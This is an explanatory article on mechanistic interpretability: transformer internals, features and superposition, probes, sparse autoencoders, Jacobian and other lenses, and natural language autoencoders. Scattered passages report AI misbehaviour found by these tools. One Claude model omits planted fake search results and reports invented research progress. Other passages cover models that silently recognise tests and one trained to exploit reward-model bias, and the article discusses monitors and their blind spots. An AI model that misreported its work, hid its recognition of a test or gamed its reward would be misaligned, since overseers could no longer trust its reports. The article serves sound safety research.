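# How Internal Representations Link Input to Output in Language Models

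## How a language model turns text into text

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and continues it, one small unit at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and nearly all of these models use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer performs a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Its designers fix the order of the operations, and training then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until it predicts large amounts of text well. The lists computed between the input and the output are the model's internal representations. Training determines what these lists represent, but nobody writes it down, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what they represent and how the model computes with them.

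In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small 18-layer model the unfinished phrase "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model continued with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model had to build the abbreviation from the words in the prompt.

### From text to vectors

Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. Rarer words often take several tokens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a sentence in which the word "crookedly" ends in the two tokens "ook" and "edly". The tokeniser in the acronym example has a marker that works like a caps-lock key, so its version of the prompt ends in a lower-case "n", and the answer "DAG"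 is the single token "dag".

The model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) called the token's embedding. Llama-3.1-Swallow, a mid-sized open model that appears in *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026), has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, 4,096 numbers in each vector and 32 layers. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3*, a very large open model from July 2026, lists about 160,000 tokens, 7,168 numbers in each vector and 93 layers.

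From here on, the model keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer reads that vector and adds to it. This vector is called the residual stream.

### What a layer adds

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in two steps, with $h$ for the vector at a position:

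$$h' = h + \text{attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

People often shorten this to $h_{\text{next}} = h + \text{attention}(h) + \text{MLP}(h)$, which is fine if you remember that the MLP receives the vector after attention has added to it.

Attention consists of many heads that run in parallel (96 in each attention layer of Kimi K3). At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at the same position and at every earlier one, multiplying the two vectors number by number and summing the results. The head leaves out later positions because the model must be able to run before those tokens exist. It scales the scores and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The head's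 output is the sum of the values multiplied by these weights, which a fourth matrix brings back to the full width of the residual stream.

The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it much longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (for instance, replacing every negative number with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix that returns it to its original length. The entries of the long vector are the MLP's neurons. Barez and colleagues write that often attention routes and combines information, while MLPs transform it and retrieve stored facts.

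In a toy version of the acronym prompt, each vector has three numbers. The first stands for "the current token is *n*", the second for "the word *Digital* came earlier", and the third for "*dag* comes next". The embedding at the last position is $h = (1, 0, 0)$.

- One attention head compares this position with the position of "Digital" and with itself, and gets the scores 1.1 and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The value at "Digital" is $(0, 2, 0)$ and the value at "n" is $(0, 0, 0)$, so the head adds $(0, 1.5, 0)$. The vector is now $h' = (1, 1.5, 0)$.
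- The MLP has a single neuron. It sums the first two numbers, subtracts 2, and replaces a negative result with zero, which leaves 0.5. It writes four times that into the third place, so it adds $(0, 0, 2)$. The layer's result is $h_{\text{next}} = (1, 1.5, 2)$.

Neither the "n" nor the "Digital" would have brought the neuron above zero alone. This is what the nonlinear step buys: the MLP can respond to a combination. (Real models also rescale the vector before each part. Barez and colleagues leave this out of their equations, because for a fixed input it changes little except the overall scale.)

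Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream after any layer equals the embedding plus all attention and MLP outputs so far. A layer can remove earlier content only by adding its negative. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) described the residual stream as a shared channel in this way. Most of the field uses this description because it lets researchers split an activation (the vector at some layer and position) into contributions from known components.

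Some of the newest open models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream made of several parallel copies, which the model mixes between layers under a constraint that keeps the signal stable. Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, in which each layer takes a softmax-weighted average of the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs (*Depth Memory*, 2026). Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, estimates that this adds about 4% to training cost and 2% to running cost, for a small but consistent gain. In such a model, an early layer's output reaches different later layers at different strengths, so we have to specify which layer is reading the stream when we describe what it contains.

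### From the last vector to the next token

After the final layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. Each row gives its token's score, called a logit. Suppose the toy vocabulary has three tokens, whose rows are $(0, 0, 2)$ for "dag", $(0, 2, 0)$ for "dig" and $(1, 0, 0)$ for "n". The final vector $(1, 1.5, 2)$ gives them logits of 4, 3 and 1. A softmax turns these into probabilities of about 71% for "dag", 26% for "dig" and the remainder for "n".

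Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Chat systems more often draw a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. Either way, the program appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes the next one from the longer text.

### Features and superposition

Each of the three numbers in the toy example has its own meaning, but the architecture of a real model gives no reason to expect this of individual coordinates in the residual stream. Neurons inside the MLPs are a more natural place to look for meanings because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, but a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

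Researchers therefore look for features. In the simplest case a feature is a direction in the space of activations, that is, a particular pattern across all the coordinates, which stands for a recognisable property or concept. On this view an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

$$h \approx \alpha_1 \phi_1 + \alpha_2 \phi_2 + \dots$$

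If $\phi$ has length one, the dot product of $h$ with $\phi$ roughly measures that feature's strength. For something to count as a feature, Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing it changes the behaviour associated with the concept.

In the acronym model, Ameisen and colleagues found features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". They traced paths from these to features that promote the matching first letters, then to a feature that promotes "DAG", and finally to the logit for "DAG". Other features indicated that the text was inside an acronym and that the acronym already began with N. "National" had almost no influence in their graph. They suspect that it steered where attention goes, which their method does not explain.

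A vector of 4,096 numbers would have room for only 4,096 features if every feature had to be at right angles to all the others. The superposition hypothesis is that models store many more than that by using directions that overlap a little. For example, two dimensions can hold five features if only one is active at a time. The features can be drawn as arrows of length one from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, labelled A to E in order. When only A is active, reading along A gives 1, reading along its two neighbours gives 0.31, and reading along the other two gives −0.81. Ignoring every reading below 0.4 recovers A correctly, and the same holds for each of the other four.

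Errors arise when features occur together. When A and C are both active, each reads only 0.19, while B, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62, so the same reader misses both true features and reports a false one. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once. Interference is much less of a problem in spaces with thousands of dimensions, which have room for enormous numbers of directions that are almost at right angles. Some evidence is consistent with few features being active at once. Ameisen and colleagues decomposed the MLP outputs of Claude 3.5 Haiku using dictionaries of up to 30 million features, and only around a hundred were active at a typical token position. The researchers choose the size of such a dictionary, though, so 30 million is not a count of the features in the model itself.

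Barez and colleagues treat both ideas as hypotheses. Neurons can come to mix concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, and some representations researchers have found are curved or spread over several interacting directions. Treating features as directions is a good approximation in many cases, and most methods in the field assume it.

### Information present and information used

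Strictly speaking, saying that an activation contains some piece of information tells us almost nothing, because the activations at every layer determine the whole prompt, whether or not the model uses all of it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers two different prompts give different final vectors at the last position, with probability one over the random starting parameters, and that ordinary training preserves this. The distance between the two vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the parameters, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters that has probability zero. It isn't zero everywhere, because it is easy to construct a parameter setting that gives the two prompts different vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons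 on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. Given the vectors at every position of one layer, their algorithm rebuilds the exact prompt from left to right, trying tokens until one reproduces the vector at that position.

A more demanding test is whether a linear probe, a small classifier fit to a model's activations, can predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. If it can, the property is present in an accessible form, though it may still not reach the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts that assign one word to a first key and another to a second, with hundreds of filler tokens in between, and then ask for the first key's word. When the small model Qwen2.5-3B picked the wrong word, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.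 These are artificial tasks and small models, but the gap is hard to dismiss. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) similarly found that when researchers disturbed a model's activations and asked it where, a probe could recover the location even when the model's answer was wrong.

To show that a model uses a piece of information, one has to change the information and see whether the output changes. In the toy model, deleting the third number from the final vector leaves $(1, 1.5, 0)$ and lowers the logit of "dag" from 4 to 0, so "dig" has the highest logit. Deleting the first number instead leaves "dag" with the highest logit. The first number indicates that the current token is "n", and although this information is still present in the final vector, the choice no longer depends on it. Deleting the same number one step earlier, before the MLP processes it, keeps the neuron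 at zero, and "dig" again has the highest logit. Whether a model uses a piece of information therefore depends on the layer as well as on the information.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Decodability is Not Causality* on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They took a probe for truth and split its direction into features. Only about 12% of the features that contributed most to the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Removing features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that were important only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When they repeated the test across five random seeds, the first two figures were closer, at 10.5% and 5.9%, so the ordering is more certain than the size of the difference.

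A null result is harder to interpret. If removing a feature doesn't change the output, the model may have a second copy of the information or another way to compute the same answer.

### One stack for reading and writing

A transformer has no marked boundary between processing its input and producing its output. Gurnee and colleagues describe the residual stream at the first layer as encoding little more than the identity of the current token. At the last layer, one multiplication gives scores for the next token. The input and output use the same vocabulary, and the same layers do all the processing in between. Images are a partial exception, since Kimi K3 has a separate vision encoder with 401 million parameters, but text has no equivalent.

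A language model's representation of its input could turn into a representation of its output gradually or suddenly. There could also be a middle stage that represents neither, and the model might or might not rely on it. The architecture allows all of these possibilities, so we need experiments on trained models to find out which ones occur. These experiments use lenses to translate activations into words and interventions to test what those activations do.

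Internal representations matter for safety because a model can form an assessment that never appears in its text. In one audit that Gurnee and colleagues describe, an automated auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model left these results out of its reply and reported invented research progress instead. Within the fabricated results, a lens on the model's middle layers ranked "fake", "injection" and "fraud" among the top words. The model had apparently classed the results as a prompt injection, which is text planted in a model's input to manipulate it, but its reply gave no sign of this.

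The presence of such information can be enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm, but it isn't enough to explain the reply. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model omitted the results because it had recognised them as fake. This is plausible, but the readout alone cannot establish it. Researchers would also have to intervene to remove the recognition and check whether the results then appear in the reply.

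## Reading what a layer represents

Researchers can read an activation, or change it and see how the output changes. Reading usually takes less compute, and reading methods differ mainly in where the concepts come from. With a linear probe, the researcher picks one concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of features from data, and a lens uses the model's own vocabulary.

### Probes and learned features

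To build a probe for whether a statement is true, a researcher collects true and false statements, runs the model on each, and records the activation $h$ at one layer and position. The researcher then searches for a vector $w$ and a number $b$ that make $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. A probe that also works on new statements may still have learned something that only correlates with truth. For example, if most of the true statements were about geography, it may have learned to detect geography. Tiwari and colleagues also found with Gemma that the features that matter most to a probe may matter little to the model's answer.

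A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train to reproduce activations:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $f$ is much longer than $h$, but training penalises errors in $\hat{h}$ and also penalises large or many non-zero entries in $f$. The network therefore has to rebuild each activation from a few columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each column is a candidate feature direction, and the matching entry of $f$ gives its strength.

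Researchers still have to work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most. These texts can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples included passages on neutron capture by bismuth, a graph-algorithms conference in Tallinn and the Hubble constant. These examples suggest the label "technical prose", but the feature also responds to hoax and April Fools' papers, and a lens applied to its direction ranked "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" near the top. When the researchers suppressed the feature in a staged blackmail scenario, the number of replies that called the scenario a test fell from 28 of 50 to 10 of 50.

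A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each transcoder feature therefore has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream. In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, a feature is active when the sum of two numbers ends in 95. Its encoder combines two imprecise pieces of evidence, responding to numbers ending in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are close to 95. Its decoder makes answers ending in exactly 95 more likely and nearby answers less likely.

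An attribution graph uses such features to trace a single output back through the model. Researchers replace the MLPs with transcoders, run one prompt, and freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from that run. Every path between two active features is then linear, so the first feature's contribution to the second is its activation times the slope along the path. The graph's nodes are the features and input tokens, and its edges are these contributions. Additional error nodes represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

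The explanation of "DAG" in the acronym example came from a graph like this. Because the graph froze attention, it could not show what role "National" played. A graph also covers only one prompt, and it partly describes the transcoders instead of the original MLPs. Gurnee and colleagues tried building graphs from lens directions, which need no dictionary and come with labels, but most of the influence on the output passed through the unlabelled remainder.

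### Changing an activation

Activation patching starts with two prompts, such as a question about the capital of France and the same question about Italy. The researcher records an activation in the Italy run, puts it in the same place in the France run, and runs the remaining layers. If the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", something in that activation affects the answer. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the difference between the prompts affects the answer. It doesn't show which part of the activation carries the difference, because the patch replaces all of it.

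More precise interventions act on one direction $v$, which we can take to have length one. Ablation removes it, and steering adds some amount $\alpha$ of it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v \qquad\qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction, and steering tests whether more of it is enough to produce a behaviour. A swap exchanges one concept for another. With the source and target directions as the two columns of a matrix $V$, the pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the amounts of each that come closest to making up $h$:

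$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\text{swap}(c) - c)$$

For example, let the source be $(1, 0, 0)$, the target $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the activation $(2, 0, 5)$. The activation contains two units of the source and none of the target, so $c = (2, 0)$. After the swap, it contains two units of the target and none of the source, and becomes $(1.2, 1.6, 5)$. The last number doesn't change. The original activation's dot product with the target is 1.2, even though it contains none of the target, because the source and target directions overlap. This is why the swap uses amounts instead of dot products.

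All of these interventions can produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes, and the output may then change only because the model is malfunctioning. A good experiment therefore repeats the intervention with a change of the same size in a random direction. Swaps need a further check. The vector for "France" may overlap with the vector for "Paris", so swapping it could change the answer directly without affecting any reasoning about countries. Comparing the country swap with a direct swap of the answer at the same layers helps to separate these explanations.

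### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. The method requires no training. It has some justification because each layer adds to the same vector, so part of the final vector may already be present in earlier layers. But a middle layer may not store "dog" along the direction that the unembedding uses for "dog".

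Suppose vectors have two numbers, and ignore the rescaling. The unembedding has the rows cat $= (1, 0)$ and dog $= (0, 1)$, and the later layers rotate every vector anticlockwise by 90 degrees. If the activation is $h = (1, 0)$, the logit lens gives "cat" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 0, so it predicts "cat". But the later layers turn $h$ into $(0, 1)$, so the model outputs "dog".

The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map $A$ and a constant $b$ for each layer, giving $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(Ah + b))$. Researchers fit $A$ and $b$ so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the toy model, the lens would learn the rotation and output "dog".

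The Jacobian lens (J-lens) obtains its map from derivatives:

$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J h)), \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

The derivative is a table, called a Jacobian, which gives the rate at which each number in the final vector changes when one number in $h$ changes by a tiny amount. $J$ averages these tables over many prompts, over positions $t$, and over the present and all later positions $t'$. A change at one position can affect later positions because attention carries it there. In the toy model the table is the rotation itself:

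$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens therefore gives "dog". The rows of $W_U J$ are the J-lens vectors, one for each token. They are $(0, -1)$ for "cat" and $(1, 0)$ for "dog". So we would add $(0, -1)$ at this layer to steer this model towards "cat", even though the unembedding's row for "cat" is $(1, 0)$.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues averaged across a thousand sequences of 128 tokens each. They measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the final layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

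### Why the average matters

In a real model, the Jacobian varies between prompts. Suppose the later layers rotate $h$ in nine contexts out of ten and leave it unchanged in the tenth. The average Jacobian maps $(1, 0)$ to $(0.1, 0.9)$, so the lens gives "dog" in every context, including those where the model is about to output "cat". The lens shows what an activation tends to make the model output across contexts, regardless of its effect in the current prompt. Gurnee and colleagues want this because they are looking for concepts the model could put into words if a prompt called for them.

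Averaging can also hide information that the model uses. If half the contexts rotated $h$ by 90 degrees to the left and half by 90 degrees to the right, the average would be zero, and the lens would show nothing even though the model used the information in every context.

Including later positions helps reveal facts that the model is storing for later use. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves the fact that he played basketball, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. In Gurnee and colleagues' quantitative tests, versions of the J-lens limited to the present position only slightly outperformed the logit lens, and Nanda attributes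 the rest of the full J-lens's advantage to later tokens.

Nanda also explains why a derivative should work better than a regression. A regression predicts the final layer from the current activation, so it also captures everything that later layers usually compute from that activation. A derivative measures which words the model would become more likely to produce if a concept were very slightly stronger. This change is too small to trigger further processing, so the result mostly reflects the concept itself.

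Suppose a number $x$ measures how strongly a layer represents France. It is 2 on prompts about France, which make up one in a hundred, and 0 on all others. The later layers pass $x$ on unchanged, and one neuron adds $3 \times \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ to the score for "Paris". On a prompt about France, the final scores are 2 for "France" and 3 for "Paris".

- A regression learns that the "Paris" score is 1.5 times $x$, which fits every prompt. It reads "Paris" at a layer where only France is present.
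- The derivative of the "Paris" score is 3 on prompts about France and 0 on the other 99, where a tiny change leaves the neuron below its threshold. The average is 0.03. The J-lens gives "France" 2 and "Paris" 0.06, so it reads "France".

If we averaged only over prompts about France, the J-lens would also skip ahead, giving "Paris" a score of 6. Nanda's argument therefore depends on both averaging over varied prompts and using a derivative.

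Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate concept, absent from both the input and the predicted output, and checked how highly each lens ranked it. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it found almost none of the intermediate concepts at positions where the next token was a full stop or a line break. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage in predicting the output came entirely from the constant $b$, which doesn't depend on the input.

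The J-lens directions also had larger causal effects. On multi-step factual questions, ablating them changed the output distribution about twice as much as ablating the logit-lens or tuned-lens directions, and swaps along them flipped the answer more often in all three Claude models tested. However, the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because the directions that best predict the output were not the ones that best reveal the computation. Although they chose the intermediates themselves, the causal tests support their interpretation.

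### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

A lens gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are often related to each other. To get a less repetitive description, Gurnee and colleagues approximate an activation as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, many combinations of vectors can add up to the same activation, and the algorithm finds only one of them.

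The more serious limit is that the lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues' template lens addresses this for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude writes passages that lead up to it, and the researchers average the activations at the point where the word would come next. They then subtract the average for all other words and correct for directions in which activations generally vary a lot. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed an answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German", which swapping the names' first fragments could not do. However, the template lens sometimes skips intermediate concepts and shows the answer, as expected from a method so close to regression.

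The vocabulary also affects which representations a readout can show. Qwen's tokeniser has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found tokens meaning "what does it mean" in J-lens readouts on ambiguous sentences. In a language where the tokeniser splits such phrases, the same representation might not appear in the readout. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise puns and wordplay, but ablating them had little effect, so their role is still uncertain.

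In roughly the first third of the layers, the J-lens output is mostly noise. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or they store such content in a form that the average Jacobian doesn't capture. The lens can't distinguish between these two possibilities. Even in later layers, some readouts make no sense.

Finally, the lens gives only a list of tokens, which doesn't show how the model binds concepts together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three, and a prompt about a tall man and a short woman could give the same list as one about a short man and a tall woman. The list also doesn't show which parts of the network computed the concepts.

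### Tests on open models

In one independent test on GPT-2, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer. The tester averaged the Jacobian over 30 sequences and checked, on 60 other prompts, how highly each lens ranked the token that GPT-2 predicted next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers compared on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium (355 million). The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. That result is harder to explain away, because the J-lens averages over later positions.

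The number of sequences is probably not why the logit lens did better. Refitting the J-lens on 150 sequences changed almost nothing, and on Sonnet 4.5 the J-lens beat the other lenses at finding intermediates even when fitted on only ten. The implementation also passed its checks, including reproducing the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced $J$. Another user had suggested that token frequency explains part of what the J-lens shows. The tester found a correlation of 0.66 between token frequency and a constant that both lenses add to their scores, but the logit lens was still ahead after the tester removed the constant.

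A few coordinates in GPT-2 take extremely large values, which may distort the J-lens's average. Leaving the opening positions out of that average improved the lens's typical rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but it still did far worse than the logit lens, which works unusually well on GPT-2. The test showed that the J-lens predicts GPT-2's text poorly, but it didn't measure whether either lens could find an unstated intermediate result, which is the J-lens's main purpose.

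*JLence*, an open-source reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, includes a test closer to that purpose. The test prompts each model for the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. In Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of 42, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens didn't rank "Paris" first until layer 31. In the smallest Qwen model, the J-lens ranked "Paris" among the top few tokens by layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked it in the hundreds or thousands in the middle layers. The J-lens had an advantage in all four models, though the test used only one prompt.

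The project also measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own prediction. In the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the logit lens matched the prediction at least as often as the J-lens. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter version, the J-lens agreed 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. The J-lens does not consistently become a better predictor as models grow, since it was the worst of the three lenses on the much more capable Sonnet 4.5. Agreement with the model's prediction looks like a poor test of whether a lens works.

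Interventions in *JLence* were less precise than the readouts. Swapping "France" for "China" changed a model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency together, as intended. The same swap should not affect answers about Germany, and it didn't in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. In an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b, it made "Beijing" the capital of Germany with a probability of 72%, so the swap had replaced something closer to "European country". Removing 40 leading directions of the J-space from that Gemma model lowered its score on multi-step reasoning by 36%, but removing 40 random directions lowered it by 32%. *JLence* used a simpler decomposition than Gurnee and colleagues did, and much smaller models, so it doesn't refute their results on Claude. It does show that a lens vector can give a useful readout even when swapping it changes more than the intended concept.

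Nanda's group reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B and failed to reproduce others. Fitting a lens takes little enough compute for many groups to try. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, it took about an hour on eight H200 graphics processors, using four prompts. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models, offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models and warns that swaps in small models easily overshoot. Nanda expects many false positives and would use the J-lens to suggest hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

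### Putting activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) replace the list of tokens with a written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation:

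$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(\text{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$$

Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser (AV) for descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor (AR) learns by ordinary regression. Before this stage, both copies train on Claude's summaries of ordinary text. This keeps the descriptions readable, which the loss doesn't require. In early runs without this step, some verbalisers began to produce garbled text that still led to good reconstructions.

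The finished systems account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the descriptions rather than in a private code shared by the two copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse.

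The descriptions still often include confabulations, plausible details that the verbaliser has invented. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such record for claims about what the model suspected or intended. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could infer things the activation doesn't contain.

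Editing a description of an activation can test whether what it describes affects the model's output. In one prompt, the system message rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than under random steering. The edit didn't mention which number to choose, so it seems to have changed something the answer depends on, rather than the answer directly. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't reproduce on the public version of the model.

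NLAs have proved useful in audits. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in other languages, the NLA's descriptions suggested that it had taken the users for native speakers of those languages. This led researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. In a separate test, an auditing agent investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit biases in its reward model (the system that scores replies during training). With an NLA, the agent could find the root cause without seeing the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help, because they had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights instead of the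 activation.

Gurnee and colleagues gave a J-lens to an auditing agent and tested the agent on eighteen claims about six transcripts. This agent did about as well as one with an NLA on four of the transcripts and clearly worse on two. On the transcript in which Claude replied in Russian, for instance, the lens showed no Russian-specific tokens before the user mentioned vodka, whereas the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian from the start. The test favours the NLA because the correct answers came from the NLA study. Still, the model kept answering in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the NLA descriptions were probably right about this transcript.

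One monitoring application is detecting when a model recognises a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description indicated that the model recognised a test. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the measured rate. This is good evidence that the measure rises and falls with awareness, but the measure doesn't show how confident the model was.

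An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so running it on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. A J-lens needs much less compute, just one matrix multiplication per layer plus the unembedding, so a monitor could run it on everything and use the NLA only on suspicious passages. Gurnee and colleagues still don't consider J-lens monitoring sufficient for safety, because a plan might depend on a concept with no single-token name, and training might make a harmful behaviour so automatic that it never shows up in the lens.

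## From tokens to words and entities in the early layers

Deleting layers one at a time helps test whether they all do the same kind of work, because if they did, each deletion would do about the same damage. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran this test on four GPT-2 models (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters) and four Pythia models (410 million to 6.9 billion), passing the residual stream unchanged through the point where each layer had been. In a second experiment, they swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Swapping did less harm than deleting, and models with more layers were less affected.

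The first layer was an exception, since removing it made the models spread their probability over a very large number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, though GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. The robustness of the middle layers makes sense because each layer adds one term to the long sum in the residual stream, and most of that sum remains when one term is missing.

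From these results and further measurements, some of which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Deleting the first layer is catastrophic, and attention is mostly local |
| Feature engineering | Builds up features from context | Probes improve quickly, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
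| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidate next tokens | From about halfway, more neurons promote particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They call this a hypothesis, with fuzzy boundaries and stages that can overlap.

The evidence for the first stage is weaker than the table suggests. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token. Lad and colleagues therefore regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, in which case deleting it would be catastrophic even if it joined no tokens. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also questions the attention measurement. The share of attention that goes to the previous five tokens falls with depth, but this could just mean that later heads attend further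 back or to more tokens.

### Three regimes in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues divide the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 into three regimes, which they call sensory, workspace and motor. They measured how similar the J-lens vectors of different tokens are at each layer, then compared these patterns of similarity between layers. The layers form three blocks, with the first covering roughly a third of the layers, followed by a long middle and a short end. Four statistics put the boundaries near 38% and 92% of the model's depth.

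- Next-token accuracy is how often the lens's top tokens include the model's own prediction. It is near zero through most of the early layers, rises slowly through the middle and jumps in the last few layers.
- Excess kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set of scores. It is zero for a bell curve. If one token in a hundred has a high score and the other ninety-nine share a low one, it is about 95. In Sonnet 4.5 it stays near zero for the first third, then rises, and falls again at the end.
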